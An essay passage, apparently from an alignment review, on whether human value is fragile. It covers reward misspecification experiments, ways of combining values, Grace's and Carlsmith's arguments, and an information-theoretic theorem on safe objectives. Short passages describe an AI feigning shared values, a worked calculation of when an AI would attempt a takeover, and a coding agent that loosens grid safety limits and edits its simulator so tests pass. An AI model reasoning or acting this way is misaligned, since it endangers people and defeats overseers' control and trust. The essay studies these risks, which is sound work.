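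Both measures also need a true reward function to compare with, which is usually available only in benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned functions with each other instead, because a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. But reward models trained on similar data could agree because they all omit the same component of value.

### Experiments that compare types of error

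In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared three types of error in reinforcement learning. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on these and scored the agents on the true rewards. They also made the agents more capable in several ways, such as giving them 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters.

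"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error in a reward. In a misweighting error, the reward includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, it measures the right thing in too small an area, such as only on roads near a motorway junction.

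The true reward fell in one of the four misweighting cases, three of the four ontological cases and the only scope case. In four of these five cases, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as they became more capable. When the reward was average speed, for example, small networks slowed the traffic slightly to let cars join the motorway. Larger networks stopped the joining cars completely, which kept the average speed high but left some drivers stuck.

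Pan and colleagues didn't have a separate category for omissions, but two of the cases they called ontological are similar. One reward for the COVID task counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger model kept both infections and average restrictions low, but did so by imposing restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of an outbreak. In the glucose task, the reward counted a patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. The larger models reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, so the true reward fell, as it had in the COVID task.

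These results suggest that omissions are more dangerous than misweightings, but nine cases are too few to establish this. The errors also weren't matched for size, so the misweightings may have been milder. One misweighting that Pan and colleagues list as harmless, in *Riverraid*, reduced the true reward when they trained the agent for longer.

Another part of the same paper shows the opposite pattern. To test methods for detecting bad behaviour, one of its authors labelled trained agents as acceptable or problematic. Sixteen of the 22 agents trained on misweighted traffic rewards were problematic, compared with 13 of the 36 trained on ontological errors. The author judged agents relative to others on the same task and left out ambiguous cases, so these figures don't show that misweighting is worse either.

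In the experiments, the true and flawed rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even when optimising the flawed one did harm, so a positive correlation isn't enough to show that a reward is safe to optimise. The correlation was also lower for trained agents than for agents at the start of training, so measuring it only at the start would have overstated how well the two rewards agreed after training.

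*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) separates missing terms from wrong values more directly. In its experiment, one agent has to estimate another's reward function. One test uses a true reward that includes interactions between pairs of variables, which the estimated reward can't represent. Another fixes the three features on which the agent's data is least informative at incorrect values. A third adds features that the true reward doesn't use. The missing terms and the wrong values involve different features, though, so a difference in results could come from how much those features matter rather than from the type of error. A cleaner comparison would reduce one feature's weight step by step to zero.

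## Why would losing one component cost everything and not just its share?

In the 100-unit example, an optimiser that ignores variety still keeps 71% of the attainable value, but *Value is Fragile* claims that losing one such component can make the future "null". The results differ because the example adds quality and variety together, so quality keeps its full value when variety is gone. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a rule for combining them that makes quality worthless without variety.

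### Four ways to combine two components

The table shows scores for four ways of splitting the 100 units between quality (a) and variety (b). Under the threshold rule, a future with fewer than 5 units of variety is worth nothing, and any other future is worth √a + √b. Each percentage is a share of the best score under the same rule.

| Quality/variety | Plain sum, a + b | Diminishing returns, √a + √b | Product, √(a × b) | Threshold |
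|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100 (100%) | 14.14 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 14.14 (100%) |
| 80/20 | 100 (100%) | 13.42 (95%) | 40 (80%) | 13.42 (95%) |
| 99/1 | 100 (100%) | 10.95 (77%) | about 10 (20%) | 0 |
| 100/0 | 100 (100%) | 10 (71%) | 0 | 0 |

If the utility function omits variety, the optimiser replaces every unit of variety with a unit of quality. This loses no value under the plain sum, where the two units are equally valuable, but loses all of it under the product, because variety falls to zero.

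The product also makes a severe misweighting nearly as bad as an omission. An optimiser that maximises √a + 0.1√b chooses roughly the 99/1 split and loses 80% of the value. When the weight on b is small, the share of value kept is about twice that weight, so a weight of 0.01 keeps only 2%. Slight errors still lose little value. Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 lead to a split of about 60/40, which scores 49 out of 50.

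Under the threshold rule, cutting variety from 50 units to 5 reduces the value by about 15%, and cutting variety any further reduces the value to zero. Any weight below about 0.23 puts variety under the threshold, so it is as bad as a weight of zero.

If the values of the components add up, the loss from omitting one also depends on how many there are. Suppose total value is the sum of the square roots of n components, and the optimiser divides 100 units equally among them. The total is 10√n. If it omits one component and divides the units equally among the others, the total is 10√(n − 1). With ten components, each provides 10% of the value, but omitting one loses only 5.1%, because its units add value to the other components. With a hundred components, the loss is 0.5%. If the values multiply instead, omitting one component reduces the total to zero, however many there are.

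It's hard to tell which rule is right by asking people which futures they prefer. For any split that uses all 100 units,

(√a + √b)² = 100 + 2√(a × b),

so the sum with diminishing returns and the product rank these splits in exactly the same order. They disagree only about how much worse one split is than another.

Gambles can distinguish the sum from the product. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, uses them to define how much a future is worth. A future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for certain is as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of near-term extinction. If extinction scores zero, a future with quality but no variety is as good as a 71% chance of the best future under the sum with diminishing returns, but no better than extinction under the product. Anyone who would take that future for certain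 over a 1% chance of the best one, with extinction otherwise, rejects the pure product.

### Moore's organic unities

Philosophers have long discussed whether the value of a thing is the sum of the values of its parts. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) introduces the question with the days that make up a life. Many people would deny that reliving one wonderful day for eighty years is as good as living eighty years of different days that are each just as wonderful. The simplest answer, that a life is worth the sum of its days, implies that the two lives are equally good.

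In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) argued that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from that sum. For example, he thought that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value. The object has comparatively little value if nobody is conscious of it, and being conscious of something dull may also be worth very little, so the great value comes from the combination.

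Moore also explained how a part can be essential to something valuable but have no value of its own, just as two stones are two in number although neither stone is two. He distinguished such a part from a means. You would lose nothing of value by removing the means to a good thing if you could still keep the good thing, but removing a part leaves something other than what you called good. This distinction matters for boredom because if variety were only a means to learning or pleasure, a future could do without it once it had another way to get them.

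Moore's principle doesn't specify how much value is lost when a part is missing. A whole can be worth slightly more than its parts or immensely more, and Moore gives no formula for the difference. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* notes that many philosophers have endorsed the principle, but casts doubt on it.

Those who do accept it disagree about whether the parts can change in value when they enter a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, Moore held that pleasure in someone else's pain is still good, but that it belongs to a whole bad enough to outweigh it. Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* calls this the "holistic" interpretation and contrasts it with the "conditionality" interpretation, defended by Christine Korsgaard, on which the parts themselves can change in value. Hurka shows that the two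 interpretations can always agree about overall value.

Suppose Yudkowsky's first mind replays an experience worth 1 point a trillion times. On the holistic interpretation, the replays are worth a trillion points, so the repetition must be bad enough to cancel almost exactly that. The penalty would have to grow in step with the number of replays, which seems a strange coincidence. On the conditionality interpretation, the experience might be worth 1 point the first time and nothing after that, so the total stays at 1 point however long the replay goes on. This is a more natural way to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion.

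### Are the three missing values conditions or separate goods?

Losing one component can eliminate all value if that component is a condition, meaning that other things lose their value without it. If it is a separate good, which adds its own value whatever else is present, losing it removes no more than that value. Yudkowsky's three examples seem to differ in which kind of component is lost.

Variety is at most a condition on the value of repeating an experience. It doesn't look like a separate good, since an endless variety of meaningless patterns would be worth little. It also isn't a condition on the value of everything else, because the mind's first experience can be excellent without any variety. Even the claim about repetition is controversial, because under the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a second identical life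 counts as much as the first.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes his essay with Moorhouse, considers what follows if each region of space and time contributes to total value independently of the others. There is then probably a single most valuable way to arrange a given amount of resources, and the best possible future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long and varied history. It might also be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, in which case the best future looks much like the one Yudkowsky considers worthless. The boredom example therefore depends on rejecting the assumption that regions contribute value independently.

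Hedonists, who think wellbeing consists only of good and bad experiences, don't count external reference (whether feelings are about something real) as a component of value. Objective list theorists also value things like knowledge and friendship. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which are in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. They say an objective list theorist might think this future had lost almost everything of value.

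A list of goods isn't enough to support that judgement, though. If pleasure is on the list and the items add up, the happiness machines still have pleasure's share of the value. Almost all value is lost only if pleasure is worth very little without the other items. Moore seems to have held a similar view. According to the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, he thought that evaluative experiences, roughly those that feel good or bad, are necessary for value in a mental life but worth little by themselves. Someone who thinks false happiness is much worse than real happiness, but much better than nothing, would instead call external reference a separate good.

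Consciousness is the strongest example of a component that other values depend on. Moore's beautiful object has little or no value when nobody is aware of it, and *Value is Fragile* holds that a universe without witnesses "might as well not be." Removing consciousness would also remove suffering, which fits the idea that consciousness multiplies both good and bad. But if wellbeing is getting what you want, and a machine can want things without feeling anything, then its discoveries might have some value even if nobody enjoyed them.

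So the product fits consciousness well. It fits variety only if repeating a good experience adds little or nothing, and it fits external reference only if false happiness is nearly worthless.

### How much of the best future would a typical one reach?

In his introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill supposes that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the expected value of the future if we survive is less than 10% of that of the best feasible future. He says these figures are close to his own views. He and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of that.

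MacAskill and Moorhouse note that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with grave moral flaws, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, often without recognising them as wrong. They think a rich and free future could have equally serious flaws. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, with little suffering and no war. Its inhabitants could still treat digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable goods for seeming unnatural. A future could also consist almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. They write that if diversity matters, such a future could lose almost all its value.

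They suggest that value may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. One of their examples has factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. If the 0.03 were 1, the product would be 0.71.

With n factors, the average product is 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.03 for five factors. The best feasible future in this five-factor model is taken to be the one at the 99.9th percentile, which scores 0.48. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, about 7% of that, and the median future scores 0.009, about 2%. Only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

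These low shares come largely from multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the same five random numbers, the median future would score 0.5 and the 99.9th percentile about 0.87, so the typical future would reach about 58% of the best feasible value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, partly by analogy, that value is a product of many factors. Individual wealth roughly follows the pattern expected if many factors multiplied together. A person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing much closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This is good evidence that one problem can remove far more than its share of a life's value. But many such lives are still worth living, so it doesn't show that one problem can remove all of that value.

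They also make an argument about scale that doesn't depend on the product. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would reach only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To get most of the attainable value, people would have to use most of those galaxies in nearly the best way.

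### Replies to the product model

The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to restrict the factors to numbers between 0 and 1, because the future could easily be worse than nothing, for example if humanity spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Moorhouse replied to a similar point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill don't think negative futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring, but left them out to keep the argument focused. Allowing negative factors wouldn't be enough to include these futures in the model, because two factors of −0.5 would multiply to +0.25, so two terrible flaws would combine into something good.

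The same post points out that hundreds of factors would make the expected value of the future absurdly small, perhaps 10^−20 of the best. In the simple model, about 66 factors would do this. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online summary of the essay, thought this weakened the case for trying to improve such a future, because fixing one factor would leave many others wrong and might raise the future's value from 10^−10 of the best to 10^−9. MacAskill agreed for 100 factors but thought this might not hold for five. He added that people could improve all the factors together.

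The average product depends heavily on whether the factors vary together. If the five factors were always equal instead of independent, their average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, with each factor still averaging 0.5. Independence may be a poor assumption for a mind that learns all its values through one process, because a process that captures happiness well might also capture autonomy well, and a bad process might fail at both.

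The random draws also represent a future that nobody is steering towards the best outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to the essay, warns against concluding from them that the expected value of the future is barely above zero. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those few. Similarly, a system trained to pursue human values could reach good outcomes even if they are rare among random ones. But if the factors multiply, getting only some of those values right wouldn't be enough.

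Moorhouse himself warned that measuring everything against the best feasible future can be misleading. A future with only a tiny fraction of that value might still have more value than the present world. Its joy and freedom would be real, and could exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. Even if value is the product of its components, losing one makes the future worthless only if that component's factor falls to zero or extremely close to it.

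### When could a future with something missing still be very good?

Someone who thinks a future could be very good without one component of value has to assume that the other components would keep most of their value without it. If the values of the components simply add up, losing one that provides a modest share of the total leaves most of the value intact. The assumption is plausible for many things people care about. A future without chess or perfume would be slightly worse, but its friendships would be worth just as much.

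A limit on total value can also help, but it protects against misweighting better than against omission. Suppose x star systems of good things are worth x/(1 + x), so that a single flourishing star system gets halfway to the maximum of 1. A civilisation with 10²² star systems could then use each one only 1% as well as possible and still come extremely close to the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that size can make up for inefficiency in this way. But if a missing component makes each star system worth zero, having more of them doesn't help.

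They also point out that, on such a view, even a small amount of bad may greatly reduce a civilisation's value. Suppose one star system in the 10²² is as bad as a flourishing one is good. If you apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the civilisation scores almost 1 minus 0.5, so one bad star system removes about half the total. If you subtract first and then apply the formula, it makes almost no difference.

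Subtracting the bad from the good first makes a very good future much easier to reach, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find the results strange. If a million good galaxies exactly cancelled a million bad ones, adding one flourishing star system would raise the score from 0 to 0.5. The formula also must measure only the difference humanity makes. If it applied to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution would be too small for the limit to matter. They conclude that few plausible views make a mostly-great future easy to reach.

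A middle position between addition and multiplication is that a missing component reduces the value of everything else without reducing it to zero, as severe pain does in an otherwise good life. If each missing component cut the remaining value by 30%, a future missing one could still be very good, but a future missing five would keep about 17% of its value, and a future missing ten would keep about 3%.

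## Is the complexity-of-value argument about omission or about distance?

If the components of value multiply, an outcome with very little of one component is almost as bad as an outcome with none. A case for fragility could therefore rest on omitted values, or on any error that takes an optimiser far enough from what people want. It's often hard to tell which of these people have in mind, partly because they treat three separate claims as one:

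- Value is complex, meaning that it takes a lot of information to specify what people care about.
- Value is fragile, meaning that some errors in the specification destroy most of the value, even if they look small.
- It is hard to make an AI pursue human values, even if somebody can specify them.

### Complex things that aren't fragile

The title of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), a paper for the AGI-11 conference, combines the first two claims. If value were complex but not fragile, a simple value system might miss most of the detail and still produce a good future. Yudkowsky was answering people who propose a simple design for a beneficial AI, or who deny that anyone needs to constrain one. He thinks the problem is solvable, though not trivially, and he recommended that the AI learn and inherit human values in detail eight years before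 Katja Grace gave learning as a reason for optimism.

*Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines complexity as high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list would reproduce it.

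The online encyclopedia entry *Complexity of value*, on Arbital, applies this idea to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty. According to Arbital, nobody could encode the list in a page of Python code. The list is long, and many of its items probably have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. For example, a program would have to distinguish friendship from flattery.

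The Alignment Forum entry defines fragility as the claim that if even a few of the rules behind our values went missing, most of us might find the outcome unacceptable. Its example, a future with all our values except novelty, is an omission. But it also compares value to a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Dialing a 7 instead of an 8 leaves nothing out, so the comparison supports a broader claim than the example does.

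A phone number also shows that something simple can be fragile. Ten digits contain only about 33 bits of information, and one wrong digit makes the number useless. A photograph may contain millions of bits, but you can change 1% of its pixels and still recognise everyone in it. An argument that value is fragile therefore has to show that value is more like the phone number than the photograph, and showing that value is complex isn't enough.

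Complexity makes fragility more dangerous. Suppose value has 100 essential parts, and a learner has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently. Its chance of getting them all right is about 37%, compared with about 90% if there were only ten. But if most parts can be wrong without much loss, like pixels in an image, having more of them does little harm.

The third claim doesn't depend on the other two. In his essay on value fragility and AI takeover, Carlsmith points out that developers could fail even if a wide range of values would lead to good outcomes, because they might lack the skill to give an AI any of those values. He also warns against assuming that they will fail just because an AI could have almost any goal, since people can aim a gun even though it can shoot in almost any direction.

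### Grace's objection

Grace objects that the usual examples "entirely exclude something". A future without boredom or consciousness would be terrible, but that doesn't imply that every departure from human values, however small, would be terrible too. The 2e guarantee supports her, since maximizing a function with a small enough worst-case error can't lead to a terrible result if a good one is attainable.

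Grace's objection doesn't show that only omissions are dangerous. A proxy can include every component of value but get the tradeoffs between them wrong, and optimizing it can then lead to a very bad point on the Pareto frontier. Grace is right that the examples support a weaker conclusion than people think, but other arguments might support a stronger one.

She also doubts the usual assumption that an AI will take over the world suddenly, with its values fixed forever. If AI systems instead gradually become a large part of the world, people can modify them, change their roles and build new ones. The outcome then depends on how strongly the faulty values push the world in a bad direction, compared with how strongly people can push back.

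Suppose an error in AI systems' values causes 2 points of damage a year, and at the end of each year people repair half of all the damage that remains. The damage left after repairs never exceeds 2 points. With the same error, it climbs towards 38 points if people repair only 5% each year, and grows by 2 points a year without limit if they can't repair anything.

Grace points out that the world is already full of agents whose values don't match those of humanity as a whole, including individuals, corporations and political movements. Laws, social pressure and campaigns for reform keep them roughly in line. She doesn't find it obvious that imperfect AI would be worse. She thinks that even if its values eventually became permanent, people might see the resulting future as a wondrous utopia, just not the best one they could have imagined.

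A commenter replied that existing agents do limited harm because they have limited power. For example, no government has eliminated dissent and no army has stopped terrorism. An AI more powerful than most other agents combined wouldn't face the same limits, even if it gained that power slowly. Another commenter worried that a system might only pretend to share its developers' values. Training would then no longer keep the system's real values close to theirs, so those values could be completely wrong instead of slightly off. The developers would also have trouble correcting an error that the system was hiding.

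These replies don't depend on omission either. They concern whether people can correct an error of any kind before it becomes permanent.

### Fragile to what?

A researcher who reviewed Grace's essay thought that she and her commenters were arguing about an incomplete question. On this view, fragility is how much worse the outcome gets when you change the values of whoever is steering, given some initial state and some process that shapes the future. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which changes you consider and on how the process works.

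Two people who agree about human values and the size of the error may therefore still disagree about whether value is fragile. Someone who imagines a single AI maximising a fixed function may say it is, while someone who imagines many limited systems under human supervision may say it isn't. The reviewer gives the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online. If society had already been good at managing their effects, people might have given up less control over their attention, and the same flaws would have done less damage.

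The review replaces the single question with three: which errors value is fragile to if the optimiser stays the same, which optimisers or groups of agents can tolerate a given set of errors, and which of those optimisers or groups people will build. The difference between omission and misweighting belongs to the first question, and Grace's doubts about a sudden takeover belong mostly to the other two.

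The reviewer also defends Yudkowsky's original claim, which is about any future not shaped by a goal system with detailed human values. That goal system could be humanity itself, so the claim isn't only about AI. The reviewer argues that a decent future takes resources, and that most goals are best served by using those resources for something else. This argument works well for a mind that wants paperclips, but less well for one that shares nearly all human values, because that mind would use its resources mostly for things people want. To show that its future would be worthless too, Yudkowsky needs a further assumption, such as that the other values count only if the missing one is present.

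The reviewer also argues that uncertainty can reduce the value you get even when no component is missing. Suppose you must commit now to collecting only apples or only bananas, without knowing which you will turn out to value. No plan can guarantee more than half of the attainable value on average, which is what you get by tossing a coin. The loss comes from having to commit before you know, so an AI that asked first could avoid it. One commenter on Grace's essay suggested that an AI which respected people's desire for control would ask permission before doing anything irreversible. People would then still be in control, even if the AI's model of their values had gaps.

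### Pieces that are hard to pin down

Another commenter found Grace's account of the argument too weak. He had once tried to work out how to build an AI that fulfils human requests, and found that "fulfil", "human" and "request" all had complicated and fragile definitions. He concluded that human value has many critical pieces that are hard to define.

Misplacing the boundary of a concept is a different problem from omitting a component. If an AI treats a sarcastic remark as a request, its objective still includes requests, but its concept of a request is wrong. Yudkowsky's aliens, who think a new shade of pixel makes a game new, misplace the boundary of boredom in a similar way. Boundary errors can do as much damage as omissions if the false cases are easier for an optimiser to produce than the real ones.

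The same commenter argued that examples of human behaviour don't settle some important moral questions, such as whether we should care about creating happy people or only about people who will exist anyway. Developers would have to write a rule for such cases, or for deciding which human choices count as mistakes, and could leave out something important.

A third commenter was more worried that people don't know what their own values are, especially in situations nobody has faced. In that case, there may be no settled true utility function against which to measure a learned function's omissions or its distance.

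### When slightly different values are enough

Carlsmith defines value as fragile if a slight difference between two agents' values is enough to make one agent's ideal future worth little to the other. He separates this from the question of whether the two agents would agree after careful thought. Similar starting opinions might be neither necessary nor sufficient for people to converge on the same values.

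In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith accepts Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are a specific kind of "slightly different", but notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a more general claim. Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long, and says that if you begin to mutate it, the value that the corresponding AI creates falls rapidly.

That claim doesn't require an omission, but it depends on how the specification stores information, because a small edit to a program can greatly change the values it encodes. Computers commonly store a number in 64 bits. If you flip the last bit of the number 1, it changes by about 0.0000000000000002. If you flip the first bit, it becomes −1. Both are one-bit mutations, but the first would almost never matter, while the second could reverse a preference.

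The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law about extreme values of a proxy. It goes roughly as follows:

1. True utility and a slightly wrong utility function are correlated among a limited set of options.
2. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger set.
3. In that larger set, the correlation breaks down.
4. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong function is therefore, on average, no better than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

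None of these steps mentions a missing component. But the third can't happen if the slightly wrong function has a small worst-case error over the larger set, at least where people care a lot about the differences between options. So "slightly wrong" must mean something else, such as nearly right in familiar cases. Carlsmith says a good argument would need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

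An omission is one good explanation for why two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but diverge elsewhere, because a component that hardly varies in the familiar cases can vary enormously in others. But there are other explanations. Carlsmith mentions total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarians, who want to maximise the average. They rank all outcomes in the same order while the population stays fixed, but can disagree when it changes.

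Suppose an optimiser can also choose the population size. It has 100 units of resources, and a person who gets r units has a wellbeing of √r − 1. To maximise average wellbeing, it creates one person and gives them all 100 units. To maximise total wellbeing, it creates 25 people and gives them 4 units each.

| Optimiser maximises | People | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 9 | 9 |
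| Total | 25 | 1 | 25 |

In this comparison, adding a component loses more value than omitting one. The average function omits the number of people, which a total utilitarian cares about, and optimising it keeps 36% of the value attainable by total utilitarian standards. The total function omits nothing an average utilitarian cares about, but it also gives weight to the number of people, which an average utilitarian thinks shouldn't count. Optimising it keeps only 11% of the value attainable by average utilitarian standards.

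The fourth step is harder to defend. A tradeoff proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, and a random arrangement of matter would almost never be on it. An optimiser that omits a component doesn't produce a random arrangement either, since it still does very well on the components it includes. Extreme optimisation of a nearly right function may go badly, but we usually have no reason to expect a result as bad as a random one.

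### Are people paperclip maximisers to each other?

Carlsmith tests the argument by applying it to people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated the best experience forever, or one in which everyone lived in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, those friends would destroy nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians might split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, each filling the universe with a kind the others thought worthless.

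If every small difference in values were fatal, you couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself after a book changed your mind a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would do much better than a paperclip maximiser, and that if small differences between people turn out not to matter much, we may learn something from this about small differences between people and AIs.

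The version of the argument based on omission has less trouble here. It implies that someone who lacks boredom would make a bad ruler of the universe, but not that everyone would. The broader version needs an explanation of why small differences are worse between a person and an AI than between two people. Perhaps AIs differ from us much more than we differ from each other, but then the differences would not be small.

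### How an AI might see a future run by people

Value fragility can also affect whether an AI tries to take over. Carlsmith argues that if fragility works in both directions, an AI whose values differ slightly from ours will see a future run by people as nearly worthless, so it has a strong reason to take control. He adds that if taking over is easy enough, an AI that expects 99% of the attainable value from a future run by people might still take over to get the last 1%.

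But the loss from an omission needn't be the same in both directions. Suppose people's utility is √(a × b), where a and b are the units spent on quality and variety, while an AI's utility is only √a. If the AI controls all 100 units, it spends nothing on variety, and people get none of the value they could have had. If people are in control, they split the units equally, and the AI still gets 71% of the value it could have had.

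If the AI would get nothing from a failed takeover and has no other objection to trying one, it should try only if its chance of success is above 71%. If it thought a future run by people was worthless, any chance of success would be enough. So even when an omission is fatal from a human point of view, it may give the AI much less reason for conflict than Carlsmith's two-way version implies.

Carlsmith also suggests that an agent could avoid fragility by caring about how things go by someone else's standards. An AI that gave some weight to whatever people value would include every component without having a list of them. Developers would still have to make sure that it gave those values enough weight and correctly understood whose values it was meant to care about.

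### Measuring the gap in bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures how much information a proxy contains about the true reward, without using components. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy wrote both this paper and the one on confusing means with ends.

In their model, each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. A designer gives an agent some information about these rewards, such as a set of comparisons, and the agent builds a proxy reward from it. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If the designer's message is k bits long, the proxy can contain at most k bits of information about the true reward.

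They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result to expect from an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best result to expect from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world to pursue an arbitrary goal. They consider settings where the second baseline is close to zero and the first is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between the two.

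Their main theorem is that if the agent's expected true reward is at least T, the proxy must contain at least this many bits about the true reward:

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))].

Here q is the expected true reward from pursuing the best unrelated goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

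If T is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be attained with a probability above one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the two parts multiply. In it, the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy needs a good first choice in most of them. Specifying a good enough choice takes about 4 bits per group, and knowing which outcomes are good in one group doesn't help identify the good ones in another. The designer therefore has to supply the 4 bits a million times. The researchers compare this to a contingency plan, in which the agent goes down a list of safe outcomes until it finds one it can reach.

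The theorem's two main conditions are that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about.

### Is the number of bits really impossible?

Half a megabyte isn't much, so the argument depends on the real numbers being far larger. The researchers consider a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of everything it will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

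For the part in square brackets to reach one terabyte when T is 0.5, q would have to be about 1 in 2^16,000,000,000,000. If q and p were both one in a billion, the total would be about 1.7 gigabytes, which developers could supply. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion that safe objectives are impractical depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

The assumption that rewards are independent matters even more. In the 100-unit example, the short formula √a + √b gives the true utility of every split. If rewards are independent across an unlimited number of outcomes, no formula can do this, and value is as complex as possible. The theorem therefore assumes an extreme version of the complexity claim instead of supporting it.

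A comment on a later dispute about Yudkowsky's argument suggests a rough limit on the complexity of human values. If they come from evolution, as Yudkowsky has argued, they must be far less complicated than the human genome, which has about three billion letters and would fit in 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. Values also depend on upbringing and culture, so this isn't a strict limit. But no proxy can contain more information about the true reward than it takes to specify that reward exactly. If human values would fit in a few gigabytes, a requirement of millions of terabytes can't apply to them.

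Real agents can generalise, and a second theorem allows for this by grouping similar outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest chance of reaching any one cell.

They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. Some useful cells might be almost always attainable, such as one containing every outcome in which the agent does nothing. The number of bits a safe objective needs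 therefore depends heavily on how well people's judgements about one situation carry over to others.

Neither theorem requires an omission, since the model has no components to omit. But the researchers' example of a catastrophe seems to involve one. A coding agent that helps run an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing the number of outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen when safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then changes the simulator so the software still passes. Its reward omits the safety of the equipment and the accuracy of the simulator.

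### A weaker agent can do better

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit will lead to a better result than a completely uninformed policy, provided the agent optimises it gently enough.

The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward, but is penalised for moving away from the original distribution. The best compromise is to multiply each policy's starting probability by e^(k × score), where k is the strength of optimisation. Cross and colleagues use the same process. It requires only that some of the starting policies might really be better than others.

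The theorem doesn't specify the size of the improvement or a way to find the right optimisation strength, so the gain could be tiny. It does support the reviewer's point that fragility depends on the optimiser as well as the error, because the same proxy can improve things at one strength and cause a catastrophe at another.

The researchers also suggest continuing to update the proxy while the agent works. Their main theorem applies to a reward that the designer fixes in advance, so it doesn't rule out an agent that asks questions and accepts corrections. They leave open whether the risk applies to a trained system that no longer learns. Such a system may not be explicitly maximising anything, even if it behaves as though it were.

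### Barnett and the value function in GPT-4

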